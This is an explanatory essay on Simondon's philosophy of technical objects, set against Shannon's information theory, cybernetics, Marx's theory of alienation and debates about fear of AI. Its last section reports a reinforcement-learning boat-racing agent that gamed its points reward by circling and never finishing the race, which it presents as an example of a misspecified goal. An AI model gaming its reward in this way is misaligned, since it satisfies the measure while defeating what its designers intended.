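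A homeostat can't change what counts as failure. Ashby imagined one on wheels that would seek bright light, and Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes a robot of this type whose goal is to stay within range of a lamp. If somebody reverses its wheels, it may find settings that bring it back, but it will never replace that goal with another. This is the best evidence for Simondon's view, but it doesn't separate machines from *all* living beings. Nothing suggests that *Stentor* reconsiders whether to avoid coloured grains. Simondon's description really fits people, who can decide to fast for a week even though hunger is clearly an essential variable.

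Simondon's argument about the future is weaker. Wiener's gun predictor responded to a position the aircraft had not yet reached. Simondon could say that the predicted position was only a present quantity inside the device, not a real future acting on it. But a cat's expectation of where the mouse will be is also a present state of the cat. If this rules out foresight in the predictor, it seems to rule it out in the cat too, unless living matter relates to the future in some other way. Simondon believed it does and explained how in his theory of information.

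Later cyberneticians conceded part of his case. From about 1970 Heinz von Foerster and others developed second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study. They asked who decides that a system has a goal, a question the 1943 paper had passed over with the words "may be interpreted". For a machine, the answer is usually its builder or user. Erkan, in *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept*, finds a critique of Wiener's first-order cybernetics in Simondon's work, so he had raised some of these doubts more than a decade earlier. But second-order cybernetics supports him only in part, because an observer also has to interpret what the cat is doing. Feyles (2022) concludes, against Bernard Stiegler's reading, that whether machines have intentions of their own remains a very problematic question in Simondon.

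A device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the late 1950s may be an exception to Simondon's claim that a machine's structure determines in advance what information it can take in. Pask ran currents through a solution of metal salts, where fine metal threads grew and dissolved. He supplied more current when the threads happened to respond to sound. According to his reports, they grew into a crude ear that could tell two tones apart, although he had built no microphone. If the reports are accurate, the device acquired a new sense, but Pask still set its goal by choosing sound and rewarding responses to it.

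The same division of labour would hold in a power station. If an engineer connected a homeostat to the governors of two generators and set it to act whenever the network ran too fast or too slow, it might well find settings that kept the speed within bounds after a fault. But those settings might also make one generator carry nearly all the load and slowly overheat, because nobody had included temperature among the variables. Somebody would have to notice the smell of hot insulation, realise that steady speed was not the only aim, and add a thermometer and a temperature limit. In 1958, as Simondon said, only a person could do that. But the work would take an afternoon, and the homeostat could then deal with overheating by itself.

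## Shannon's and Simondon's theories of information

Once an engineer has wired a thermometer to the homeostat, the machine receives signals about heat that could not reach it before. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States, showed how to calculate the amount of information in such signals. He wanted to know how much a telephone or telegraph line could carry. Simondon accepted the theory for that purpose, but he thought it left out the most important thing about information, that it can change whatever receives it.

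### How Shannon measured information

In Shannon's model, a source selects a message and a transmitter turns it into a signal. The signal travels through a channel, such as a wire or a band of radio frequencies, where noise may alter it. A receiver turns the signal back into a message for the person or machine at the destination.

A message is one of a set of possible messages. An engineer has to build a line that can carry any of them, since nobody knows in advance which one the source will select. Shannon therefore measured information by how many possibilities there are and how probable each one is. He used logarithms so that two punched cards would hold twice as much information as one. Adding a relay to a group doubles the number of possible states but adds only one unit of information. This unit, the amount one relay can store, is called a bit, short for binary digit.

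The average information per message, which Shannon called entropy, is

H = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where *p* is the probability of each possible message and Σ means adding up the results for all of them.

Suppose that a dial at a distant substation has eight settings, all equally likely. Each has a probability of 1/8, and −log<sub>2</sub>(1/8) = 3, so a report of the setting carries 3 bits. An operator could find the setting by asking three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Another dial has four settings, and some are more likely than others:

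| Setting | Probability *p* | −log<sub>2</sub> *p* | Contribution to H | Possible code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | 111 |

The contributions add up to 1.75 bits. With the code in the last column, reports need 1.75 pulses on average, compared with 2 if every setting had a two-pulse code. Telegraph operators already saved time this way by using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. A dial that moves through a fixed cycle at known times carries no information, because the operator could work out the setting from a clock. Each setting has a probability of 1 when its turn comes, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

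Noise reduces the amount of information a line delivers. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary signals a second and reverses one in a hundred at random. It delivers about 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which signals are wrong. If the line reverses half of them at random, 1,000 unpredictable signals still arrive every second, but they carry no information about the message.

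Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. Messages often have meaning, he wrote, but this is irrelevant to the engineering problem. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, written for Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver explained that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. He separated the problem of transmitting symbols accurately from the problems of whether they convey the intended meaning and whether that meaning affects what people do. Simondon's objections are mostly about these last two problems.

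### Sand heaps and trained operators

Simondon criticised Shannon's theory in a lecture to the Société française de philosophie on 27 February 1960, published in Portuguese as *Forma, informação, potenciais* (2017). In the discussion afterwards, he asked his listeners to imagine pouring sand over a table. Transmitting the position of every grain would take more information than transmitting a page of summaries by the most advanced mathematicians of the day. He concluded that the theory confuses meaningful unpredictability with meaningless unpredictability.

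The objection is only partly right. The theory does separate the message from noise added during transmission, as the calculation for the noisy line shows, but it can't separate meaningful from meaningless content at the source. If somebody wants to transmit a heap of sand, every grain is part of the message.

Simondon had made a similar point in his thesis on individuation, in a chapter published in English on a blog as *Individuation of Perceptive Units and Signification* (2011). He wrote that a television picture of a meaningful text takes as many signals as a picture of letters in random order. This was true of 1950s television, which sent every point of the picture whatever it showed, but Shannon measured what the best code would need. Letters chosen at random from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space carry about 4.75 bits each. English carries roughly half that, by Shannon's estimate,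 because a reader can often guess the next letter. So by Shannon's measure, random letters carry more information than meaningful text of the same length, which supports Simondon's complaint more strongly than his own example did.

Simondon's criticism applies to Shannon at least as well as to Wiener, because a heap of sand is full of surprises in Shannon's sense. Digital Milieu's *The notion of information in Simondon* argues that the criticism fits Wiener better, because for Shannon information is surprise. Wiener did describe information differently from Shannon, connecting it with organisation.

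Simondon also objected that the theory assumes a sender and a receiver who are already complete and have already agreed on a code. He said that only content can pass between them, never the code. He gave the example of a square drawn on a white page. A television camera would need nine million separate signals to transmit it, but a person could write that the page has a square on it, nine centimetres on each side and midway between the two edges. That sentence has about a hundred characters, so at five bits a character, as on the teletype machines Shannon described, it takes about 500 bits. The message can be this short because the reader already knows what a square is. Shannon's theory explains why this knowledge shortens the message, but not how the reader acquired it.

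Simondon saw a paradox in training, too. A beginner has to watch every dial on a machine, while an experienced operator can predict most of the readings and so gets little information from them. The better the operator and the machine match, the less information passes between them. This is a paradox only if more information is always better, which Shannon didn't claim. Simondon also had a related worry, with better grounds, that a science of human beings built on this theory would make adjustment the highest value. He said that homeostats and electronic tortoises are devices for adjusting, and he thought this model didn't fit human thought.

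The number of bits doesn't show how much a signal matters, either. Suppose a loudspeaker announces that the 8.15 train is cancelled. Two people on the platform thought this equally unlikely, so the announcement carries the same number of bits for both, but only one of them was going to catch the train. In Simondon's terms, the announcement has a greater intensity of information for that person. He thought that people perceive in order to increase this intensity. He observed that raising the contrast of a photograph makes objects easier to recognise even though information is lost. Reducing each point from 16 possible shades of grey to black or white, for example, cuts the most it can carry from 4 bits to 1. He also cited the zoologist Adolf Portmann's observation that a young child who has seen a lion or a tiger once doesn't forget it.

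### Between chance and regularity

In Part Two of his book on technical objects, Simondon placed information halfway between pure chance and absolute regularity. This doesn't match Shannon's H, which is zero for complete regularity and highest for pure chance.

AM radio illustrates Simondon's view of information. A station sends out a steady wave, and the listener tunes the set to it. Neither the steady wave nor the hiss between stations gives the listener any information. The announcer's voice arrives as changes in the strength of the wave. The listener can't foresee these changes, but the set can pick them out because the wave is otherwise regular. In Simondon's terms, the regular form is a condition for receiving information, and the information is an unforeseeable variation of that form.

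Simondon's description is consistent with Shannon's theory, which describes the same situation by subtracting the effect of noise from the variety of the signals that arrive. Simondon adds that the receiver needs some structure before it can receive anything, and he went on to ask where that structure comes from.

### The seed and the solution

His answer starts with crystals. Something is metastable if it is stable for the moment but holds energy or tension that a small event can release. A reusable hand warmer is an example. Its pouch contains a salt, sodium acetate, that dissolves when you heat the pouch in boiling water. The salt stays dissolved as it cools, although it would be more stable as a solid at room temperature. When you bend the small metal disc inside, a few crystals form, and within seconds the whole pouch sets and warms to over 50 °C. Almost all of that heat comes from energy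 stored in the liquid, not from the first crystals.

Simondon described such growth as a spreading process. A seed crystal orders the layer of liquid next to it. That layer solidifies and acts as a seed for the next, so the boundary between solid and liquid moves outwards. A microscopic seed can produce a single crystal of several cubic decimetres. Simondon called this process transduction and compared the moving boundary to an amplifying relay. In a triode, a few volts on the grid can control a current driven by 100 to 300 volts. In a crystal, the seed supplies the structure and the liquid supplies the energy.

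This is the model for what Simondon meant by information, often written "in-formation" to distinguish it from Shannon's. Information in his sense is the operation by which a system with unresolved tensions takes on a new structure, so whether something counts as information depends on the state of the receiver. A grain of sodium acetate dropped into fresh water, for example, just dissolves. The seed must also suit the liquid. In the lecture, Simondon said that it must belong to the same crystal system, though he allowed some freedom. The thesis mentions cases in which a crystal of another substance starts and directs the growth. He also granted that molecules meeting by chance can sometimes act as a seed.

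A crystal can take on a structure only once, because forming spends its energy and leaves it with nothing further to receive. Simondon thought living beings differ because they keep themselves metastable, so each new structure leaves them able to take on others. He compared a living being to a crystal that permanently keeps a metastable medium around itself.

### Two eyes and one depth

Simondon's other main example is seeing with two eyes. Suppose two pencils stand upright in front of your nose, one 50 centimetres away and the other 5 centimetres behind it. If your eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, the left eye sees the near pencil about a third of a degree to the right of the far one, and the right eye sees it the same amount to the left. As flat pictures, the two images contradict each other. If you kept both as they are, you would see double, and if you kept only what they have in common,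 you would lose the difference between them. Instead, you see one pencil behind the other.

Simondon called the mismatch disparation, a term from the study of vision. It makes the flat images incompatible, but with a third dimension it shows how far apart the pencils are. He thought knowledge often grows this way. Experiences of the same thing pile up and partly contradict one another until somebody finds a new dimension in which the contradictions become useful evidence.

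In the same year as the lecture, Béla Julesz, who also worked at Bell Laboratories, published good evidence for the part about vision in the company journal that had printed Shannon's theory. He had a computer make pairs of pictures out of random black and white dots. In a pair of pictures 100 dots wide and 100 high, for example, the two might be identical except that a block of 40 by 40 dots in one has been moved four columns sideways and the gap filled with new random dots. Either picture alone looks like the snow on an untuned television, but someone who views a different picture with each eye sees a square floating in front of the background or behind it. Neither picture contains a visible square, so the square can come only from the relation between them.

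Shannon's theory can describe these pictures too. The first takes 10,000 bits, one for each dot. The second adds only a few bits for the block's position and how far it has moved, and 160 bits for the new dots in the gap. Of these, only the few bits about the block matter to the viewer, but H counts them all equally. This supports Simondon's view that the number of signals is different from what a receiver gets from them. It doesn't show that the receiver has to be alive, since a computer can find the block by sliding one picture over the other and looking for matches.

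### Tension of information

In the 1960 lecture, Simondon proposed that information has a quality as well as a quantity. He called this quality tension, which in French also means voltage. One generator has a higher voltage than another if it can drive the same current through more resistance. By analogy, a form has a higher tension if it can overcome more obstacles and organise more varied fields. He defined the tension of information as a scheme's capacity to be received as information by receivers not specified in advance. Shannon's measure requires the possible messages and their probabilities to be specified first.

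Simondon's example was Aristotle's distinction between form and matter, which he said had a high tension because it had organised thought in very different cultures for twenty-four centuries. This is a poor test, because universities and churches taught the distinction for much of that time, so its long life partly reflects their influence. Simondon added that a seed too unlike the field it enters has no tension in relation to that field. A scheme's tension therefore depends on the receiver, and anyone who wanted a single figure would have to decide which receivers to include.

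A high tension does not show that information is true. Simondon thought his theory could explain the Great Fear of 1789, when rumours of brigands spread through rural France in a few weeks. The rumours were mostly false, but people in the countryside were ready for them. Simondon accepted this consequence, and told the philosopher Jean Wahl that a tense situation can produce the worst as well as the best.

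Simondon never gave a formula or a unit for tension. He said that it could, for the time being, be measured only by experiment, but he described no such experiment. The formula in the lecture, −log *P*, comes from the engineers. Barthélémy, a sympathetic reader, considers Simondon's thinking about information a programme and not a complete theory.

His audience had a more basic objection. Gabriel Marcel pointed out that "difference of potential" has a precise meaning in physics and becomes suspect when applied to people and groups. Hyppolite said that Simondon hadn't explained meaning but had only imagined it through a metaphor of potentials and tensions. He also asked where the first seeds come from, and Simondon admitted that he hadn't looked into it. Bardin, Carrozzini and Rodríguez (2019), in *The Work of Simondon*, see this resistance as part of the reason the complete thesis on individuation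 didn't appear until 2005.

Simondon denied that he was using a metaphor. He held that the same operation really takes place in crystals, perception and thought, and that this justifies the analogy. But he acknowledged that he was postulating this operation and that the analogy would be invalid without it. In *Individuation and scientific thinking*, Hewlett (2021) partly defends him by arguing that examples such as crystals serve as evidence for his account as well as inspiration. Hewlett also warns that science develops by correcting its errors, so it may not give a philosophy the stable foundation it needs.

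The objection is serious because Simondon named nothing in binocular vision that corresponds to the measurable heat a hand warmer releases. In both cases, an unsettled state gives way to a new structure. This similarity makes the comparison helpful, but it doesn't show that one physical theory covers both.

### How much a machine can take in

Simondon told Hyppolite that language informs people only if there is tension in the receiver, such as an expectation or a need. A message about a problem that doesn't concern us is as dead as grains of sand. The condition is simpler for a machine, which a signal can inform only if something in the machine's operation is still undetermined.

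Shannon's theory can make this condition exact. The calculating machine in the earlier example, with three switches left free, has eight possible responses, so a signal can determine at most log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits of what it does at any one time. A machine that runs off a fixed cam has only one possible response, so a signal can determine log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits of what it does.

The same theory can be used to distinguish a useful margin from mere looseness. Suppose that worn contacts make the machine settle in the right configuration half the time and in the next one along the other half. If all the signals are equally common, an observer still sees eight equally common responses. But knowing the signal now leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the response, so the signal determines only 2 bits instead of 3. The machine's operation has become less determinate, and it takes in less information.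 Simondon could say only in general terms that the margin has to lie at critical moments, but an engineer can use this theory to calculate how well a given margin works.

We still can't tell from a figure of 3 bits whether the switches respond to a thermometer or to the vibration of passing lorries. The machine also doesn't undergo in-formation in Simondon's full sense, because a relay returns to its former position when the current stops, and its range of responses is unchanged. A hand warmer that has set stays solid when the disc straightens, but it can't respond to another seed until somebody boils it. Simondon thought that signals make a lasting change in the structure of living beings and leave them able to receive more, but his open machines were closer to the relay.

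### Another question or a rival theory?

Shannon and Simondon were mostly answering different questions. Shannon wanted to know how many signals it takes to reproduce a message somewhere else, while Simondon wanted to know how a signal can give its receiver a new structure. Simondon called the assumptions of Shannon's theory legitimate in technology, and nothing about crystals could change the fact that the four-setting dial carries 1.75 bits. The theories conflict when someone uses Shannon's measure to explain learning, perception or society. Weaver had encouraged this use by adding that the engineering side of communication might be relevant to meaning.

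Later engineering weakened one of Simondon's objections, that a code can't pass between sender and receiver. In the 1970s Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv found ways to compress a text without the sender and receiver agreeing on a code beforehand. In their 1978 method, both sides start with an empty dictionary. Whenever a new string of letters comes up, the sender transmits the dictionary number of the part already there, plus one more letter, and both sides add the new string to their dictionaries. After a while a common word needs only one number, and the receiver has learned the code from the messages. Simondon could fairly reply that the two sides still had to agree on a fixed rule for building dictionaries, but this would replace his claim about codes with a narrower one about the rules for making them.

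### Measures that include the receiver

Hyppolite suggested that Simondon had abandoned information theory too early, and that he could have clarified the difference between meaning and message by thinking about what the theory presupposes. Other researchers have tried to do this with calculations.

In 1952 the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel measured the content of a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. Suppose a generator may be on or off, a valve open or shut, and an alarm ringing or silent, which gives eight equally likely states. "The generator is on" rules out four of them and carries 1 bit. "The generator is on and the valve is open" rules out six and carries 2 bits. Unlike Shannon's measure, theirs applies to the content of sentences, but it oddly assigns infinitely many bits to a contradiction, because a contradiction rules out every state. It also gives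 the same result whether or not a person needs to know about the generator.

The British physicist Donald MacKay came closer to Simondon in the same decade. He held that the meaning of a message is its effect on the receiver's readiness to act. The person who had planned to catch the 8.15 is now ready to run for a bus, while the other person on the platform is ready for the same things as before. This effect captures what Simondon called intensity, but it is hard to calculate for a real person because nobody has a list of everything that person is ready to do.

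In 2005, Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much new data change an observer's beliefs, which a computer can calculate. It can handle the case of the heap of sand. A viewer who is almost certain that a television is showing snow receives a huge number of Shannon's bits with every new frame, but the frames barely change that belief, so the surprise is close to zero. If a face appears, the viewer abandons the belief and the surprise is large. When Itti and Baldi tracked people watching video clips, 72% of their shifts of gaze went to places that were more surprising than average. This is decent evidence that the measure is related to what attracts attention, though a flickering light can be surprising without mattering to anyone.

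In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert defined semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to go on existing. To measure it, they scramble the connection between the system and its surroundings in a model and calculate how much worse the system maintains itself. For example, a bacterium's movements might depend on both the sugar and the light around it. If scrambling the connection with sugar makes it starve and scrambling the connection with light makes no difference, only the information about sugar is semantic. This definition comes close to Simondon's demand that the receiver should have something at stake, and unlike tension, semantic information can be measured in bits. But measuring it requires a good model of the system, and the definition can't explain why a poem or a proof matters to someone whose survival doesn't depend on it.

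James Crutchfield and Karl Young's statistical complexity, from 1989, also fits Simondon's remark about chance and regularity. It is the amount of memory needed to predict a process as well as possible. An endless run of heads scores zero, and so does a fair coin, since remembering past tosses doesn't help in either case. A coin that is fair except that it never lands tails twice in a row scores about 0.92 bits, because you have to remember whether the last toss was tails. The match is imperfect, because a fixed cycle of 1,000 different steps scores about 10 bits although it contains nothing unforeseen.

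None of these measures covers the step Simondon cared about most, in which the receiver gains a new way of interpreting what it receives. Bayesian surprise, for instance, depends on a set of hypotheses chosen beforehand. If those hypotheses all describe flat pictures, an observer can see any number of image pairs and shift belief from one hypothesis to another without ever considering that one pencil is behind the other.

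## Alienation, fear and worship of machines

Simondon thought most people of his time had ideas about hand tools and living beings but hardly any about machines as such, so they mistook machines for one or the other. In the 1958 introduction, he described this misunderstanding as the greatest cause of alienation in the contemporary world. By alienation he meant people's separation from machines whose workings and meaning they do not know, and he insisted that the machines themselves do not cause it.

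### Fear, worship and the robot

Simondon found two contradictory attitudes toward machines in the culture around him. People treated machines as mere assemblages of matter, with a use but no further meaning. They also supposed that machines were robots with hostile intentions, always likely to attack or revolt. They therefore talked of putting machines at the service of man as a precaution against revolt. This precaution assumes that machines are robots, because mere matter cannot revolt.

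The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers who rise up and kill almost everyone. Čapek took the name from a Czech word for forced labour. Simondon called the robot a myth and said it was no more a machine than a statue is a living being. He observed that educated people who would never attribute good or bad will to a figure in a painting still talk about machines that threaten humanity as if those machines had souls.

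Simondon distinguished robots from automatons in a 1953 text, which Alombert includes among her extracts. A robot's function is to imitate a human being, so it needs a spectator to deceive. His examples start with Greek statues and include the statue of Memnon, which made sounds when the rising sun struck it. An automaton has a task to do, and often does it in a way no person would. The calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris, for example, counted in binary, which would be hard for a human calculator. The decimal system suits people but would have required many more parts.

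A chatbot doesn't fit this distinction well. It does tasks, like an automaton, but its makers have also trained it on text that people wrote and given it a name and a friendly manner. By the 1953 definition it is partly a robot, because some of its effect depends on a spectator. This suggests that the myth is harder to resist when the machine says "I", though it doesn't contradict Simondon's 1958 denial that anything with a will stands behind the imitation.

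Simondon traced the worship of machines to people who know them well. He argued that culture recognises works of art as meaningful but machines only as useful. People who feel that a machine has meaning therefore want to give it a higher status, and the only one available is that of a sacred object. He thought this idolatry led to a technocratic wish for unconditional power. The man who wants to dominate other people, he wrote, invents the android, a machine that would think, will and live for him. He could then stay behind it, free of danger and any feeling of weakness, and triumph through it. Simondon called this an abdication, because the man hands his humanity over to the machine.

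Simondon ranked automatism, a machine's ability to run unattended, low among the things a machine can do. People who fear machines and people who worship them both mistakenly assume it is the highest. The fearful imagine that a machine running unattended is a creature with purposes of its own, while the admirers think it is close to perfect.

The diagnosis is shrewd, but Simondon offered no evidence about people's motives. His description of the man behind the android fits a commander who sends armed drones from a safe distance, though a drone looks nothing like a person. It doesn't fit a manufacturer who automates a screw lathe to save on wages, or a blind passenger who wants a driverless taxi.

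Simondon's 1960–61 lecture course gives a more domestic example of the same mistake. In a passage quoted by Reigeluth, he says that the modern washing machine is magical because it is automatic, not because it is a machine. He compares it to the fairy tales in which an exhausted housewife falls asleep and gnomes finish her work overnight, and says that "modern" means "magical" to the user's subconscious. Reigeluth adds that a breakdown becomes a small drama, since the owner doesn't know what is wrong and depends on a specialist to restore the magic.

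### The machine as a stranger

Simondon compared this attitude to machines with xenophobia. A xenophobe refuses to see that a foreigner is human, and Simondon thought people likewise refuse to see the human effort and invention that went into a machine. He also thought philosophy had a duty towards technical objects, analogous to its role in abolishing slavery.

The comparison works best for the thought that has gone into a machine. Near the end of *On the mode of existence of technical objects*, Simondon (2017) wrote that people who merely use a machine learn no more from it than they would from a book used as a wedge. Someone who works out why a cylinder head has ribs has to follow some of the engineer's reasoning, and so learns how the engineer solved a problem. Simondon thought this made the machine a link between people, even if the engineer died long ago.

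The comparison with xenophobia works less well for fear. A foreigner can suffer from prejudice, and nobody has shown that a machine can. The xenophobe is also usually wrong about the foreigner's intentions. But a weaver who sees a power loom arrive at the mill can expect a lower wage without believing that the loom has a will, and she may be quite right about the mill owner's intentions.

### Owners, workers and machine-breakers

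Karl Marx's theory of alienation starts from the weaver's situation. As *Alienation Beyond the Human* (Fritz, 2021) summarises his 1844 manuscripts, workers under capitalism are alienated in four ways. What they make belongs to someone else and confronts them as an alien object. Their work feels like another person's activity. They lose touch with what Marx called their species-being, roughly the free and creative activity that makes them human. They meet other people only as owners or as competitors for work.

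Simondon took the Marxist theory of alienation to be mainly about ownership. He agreed that factory workers, unlike eighteenth-century craftsmen, did not own their means of production. But he thought they had also lost something physical and mental, because they served machines instead of directing tools as craftsmen had. Owners had no better relation to the machine, since they knew only its price and its output. If both are alienated from the machine, giving the factory to the workers, or to a state that acts in their name, does not end the alienation.

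He had some evidence for this. Barthélémy notes that the sociologist Georges Friedmann made the same argument at about the same time and insisted that this kind of alienation existed in communist countries too. An assembly line in a Soviet factory could be just as deadening as one in Detroit. This shows that state ownership wasn't enough to end alienation. It is weaker evidence about ownership by the workers themselves, because Soviet workers had little say in how their factories ran.

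Simondon went further in the book's conclusion and argued that work as such is the source of alienation. He thought this alienation was older than capitalism, and that the economic alienation Marx described was only one variety of it. He also criticized the industrial psychologists of his day, who tried to solve the problems of work by improving human relations in the factory. In his view, both Marx and the psychologists looked for the cause outside work. His alternative was technical activity, in which a person understands, adjusts and continues to invent the machine instead of merely using it to make a product.

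Reigeluth answers that Marx's theory was about more than ownership. In *Capital*, Marx described how a worker who repeats one operation all his life turns his whole body into the organ of that operation, and he wrote of an industrial pathology that affects body and mind. This is very close to the alienation that Simondon accused Marxists of missing. Marx and Simondon disagree more about its cause. For a Marxist, employers break work into fragments because that makes it cheaper and easier to control, so the damage to the worker's mind is a result of who is in charge.

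Reigeluth also points out that the owner never has to feel his alienation, because property law, the police and the administration protect him from it. An owner who doesn't understand looms can hire someone who does, while a weaver whose skill the loom has replaced may lose her living. Simondon can truthfully call both alienated, but using one word for both obscures the difference in what they stand to lose, which is what matters most to the weaver.

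Reigeluth objects that Simondon mistook the machine-breakers' struggle over the balance of power for hostility to machines. He adds that breaking machines may have been the only way workers could attack a system of property that gave them no other say. The history of the English Luddites of 1811–16 mostly supports him. The stocking frames that knitters broke in Nottinghamshire were a familiar technology, dating from 1589. The knitters tended to target the frames of employers who cut rates or sold shoddy goods, and often left others alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952).

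In Yorkshire, the croppers who finished woollen cloth attacked machines that replaced their skill, so there the technology itself was part of the quarrel. They broke the shearing frames because they had a very accurate idea of what the machines would do. When Simondon wrote that the opposition between man and machine covers only ignorance or resentment, he left out people who understand a machine and have good reason to oppose how someone else means to use it.

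Ownership also affects which machines get built. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating machine tools in the United States in the late 1940s. With record-playback, a machinist cut the first part by hand while a tape recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers in an office worked out the movements and put them on the tape. Record-playback would have kept the machinist as the inventor of each job, much as Simondon wanted, but industry chose numerical control. Noble argued that managers liked it because it took control away from the shop floor. They also had technical reasons, since aircraft makers needed curved shapes that nobody could cut accurately by hand. Still, the case supports the criticism in the paper *Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* that Simondon underestimated political and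 economic influences on how technical objects develop.

Technical education and a change of ownership address different problems. A mechanic can lose his job even if he understands every machine in the factory, and more training won't help him. Workers who own their machines through a cooperative may still have to stop work until the manufacturer sends someone with the right key to open them. Simondon was right that a change of ownership doesn't solve the cooperative's problem, but he was wrong to treat the mechanic's problem as more superficial.

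### Technical culture

Simondon's remedy for alienation was technical culture, a general knowledge of how machines work and relate to people. He wanted schools to teach it on a par with literature and science, enlarging the existing culture without replacing any of it. He also proposed a new profession of technologists, or "mechanologists", who would explain machines to society as psychologists and sociologists explain people.

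In *Culture and technics*, a translation of a 1965 essay, Simondon (2015) gave the proposal a broader basis. He began with the word "culture", which originally referred to growing crops. A farmer improves plants by preparing the soil, whereas a breeder changes the animals themselves, often for the worse. Simondon thought that what we call culture works more like breeding, because it acts directly on people, training them in habits and prohibitions from childhood. Technical activity acts on people indirectly by changing their environment. Because both are techniques that human beings use to shape human beings, he concluded that it makes no sense to set one against the other.

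Simondon argued that the real conflict is between techniques on different scales. Before industry, each people had its own ploughs and way of drawing water, and the effects stayed mostly local. Some effects were long-term, as when people cut wood to keep warm and the pattern of rainfall changed a century later, but nobody planned for them. Industrial techniques reach beyond any one group, so some groups have to live with changes they had no part in making. He observed that the groups that revolt against technology in the name of culture are generally small.

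Simondon thought education made the conflict worse. Children absorb the values of their group early and meet technology much later, as workers and consumers, so the two never combine. He wanted technical education to begin sooner and more of cultural education to come later. He didn't want teachers to rely on everyday objects, because a car is as much a status symbol as a machine, and because much of what makes such objects work lies outside them. An automatic telephone is simpler than an old rural one, which needed its own battery and a magneto to place a call, but only because the network now does that work, so a child who takes the newer one apart learns little about telephony. Simondon recommended teaching about components, which are the same in many different objects, and about large networks.

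By this standard, lessons in how to use an app or write a good prompt would hardly count as technical culture. In Sensorium Journal's *Simondon* (2021), Stefano Daechsel similarly distinguishes being able to use technology from being able to formulate the problems it is meant to solve. He sees the beginnings of a technical culture in free software and in the maker movement, whose members build their own electronics and share the designs. But he concedes that companies have easily taken over both movements, and that few people join without a background in computing or design. He thinks this culture would need widespread technical education and changes in regulation to develop further.

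In a more troubling part of the 1965 essay, Simondon admired what he called major technical acts, which go to the limit of what an age can do and are justified afterwards by the needs they create. His example was Gustave Eiffel's Garabit Viaduct, whose two half-arches hung from cables over the river Truyère until they met in the middle. Eiffel declared that there would be no wind, and there was none. Simondon called such an act a wager and an acceptance of danger. He didn't ask who accepts the danger. That question matters a great deal to villagers downstream of somebody else's dam, who may understand the dam perfectly well and still want a vote on it. *Introduction to Simondon* identifies this as the gap in his programme, since he took the position of power for granted and trusted political institutions to be neutral.

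### Is fear of AI fear of a robot?

If Simondon was right about the robot, many warnings about AI seem to repeat the mistake he described. Several writers have argued this, mostly without citing him. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, wrote in a 1960 reply to Norbert Wiener in *Science* that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

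*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, makes a biological version of the argument. Animals want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured those that did. Intelligence is separate from these drives, and a machine that never had to compete for food or mates has no reason to acquire them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Simondon would have agreed with that comparison, but he might have objected to the title, which comes close to the worship of machines he described.

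In the note on individuation that Alombert includes, Simondon wrote that the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt and the machine can't. A machine may malfunction in a way that resembles madness in a living being, but to revolt, in his sense, is to give up one set of aims for another. A person can do this in the course of a life, while even a machine that adapts well still adapts to the purpose its makers gave it.

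This is a strong argument against the fear that a machine will resent its treatment or want power for its own sake. Anyone who expects this has to explain where the resentment or desire would come from. Training on human writing is one possible source, which neither Simondon nor Samuel had to consider. The argument also doesn't address the fear of a machine that does exactly what its purpose requires when the purpose is wrong.

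### Danger without a will

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the essay Samuel was answering, is about such a machine. Wiener imagined a government training a machine to fight a nuclear war by having it play war games. If its makers define winning the way games usually do, the machine may win at the cost of everyone on its own side, without having rebelled. Wiener compared it to the magic in folk tales that grants a wish literally, and concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

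Wiener thought speed made this urgent. Somebody can notice and correct a badly chosen goal if the machine acts slowly, but if it finishes before anyone understands what it is doing, being able in principle to stop it doesn't help. He also used the comparison with slavery, writing that masters want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together.

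Simondon's reason why a machine can't revolt strengthens Wiener's case. A slave can refuse a monstrous order because a person can change aims, but a machine that can't question its purpose will carry it out.

In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

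A machine's speed can magnify its errors. In August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital revived a piece of old code, and the firm's system began sending unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it sent more than 4 million in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Simondon would have said, correctly, that the machine had malfunctioned rather than revolted, but the malfunction still lost Knight over $460 million.

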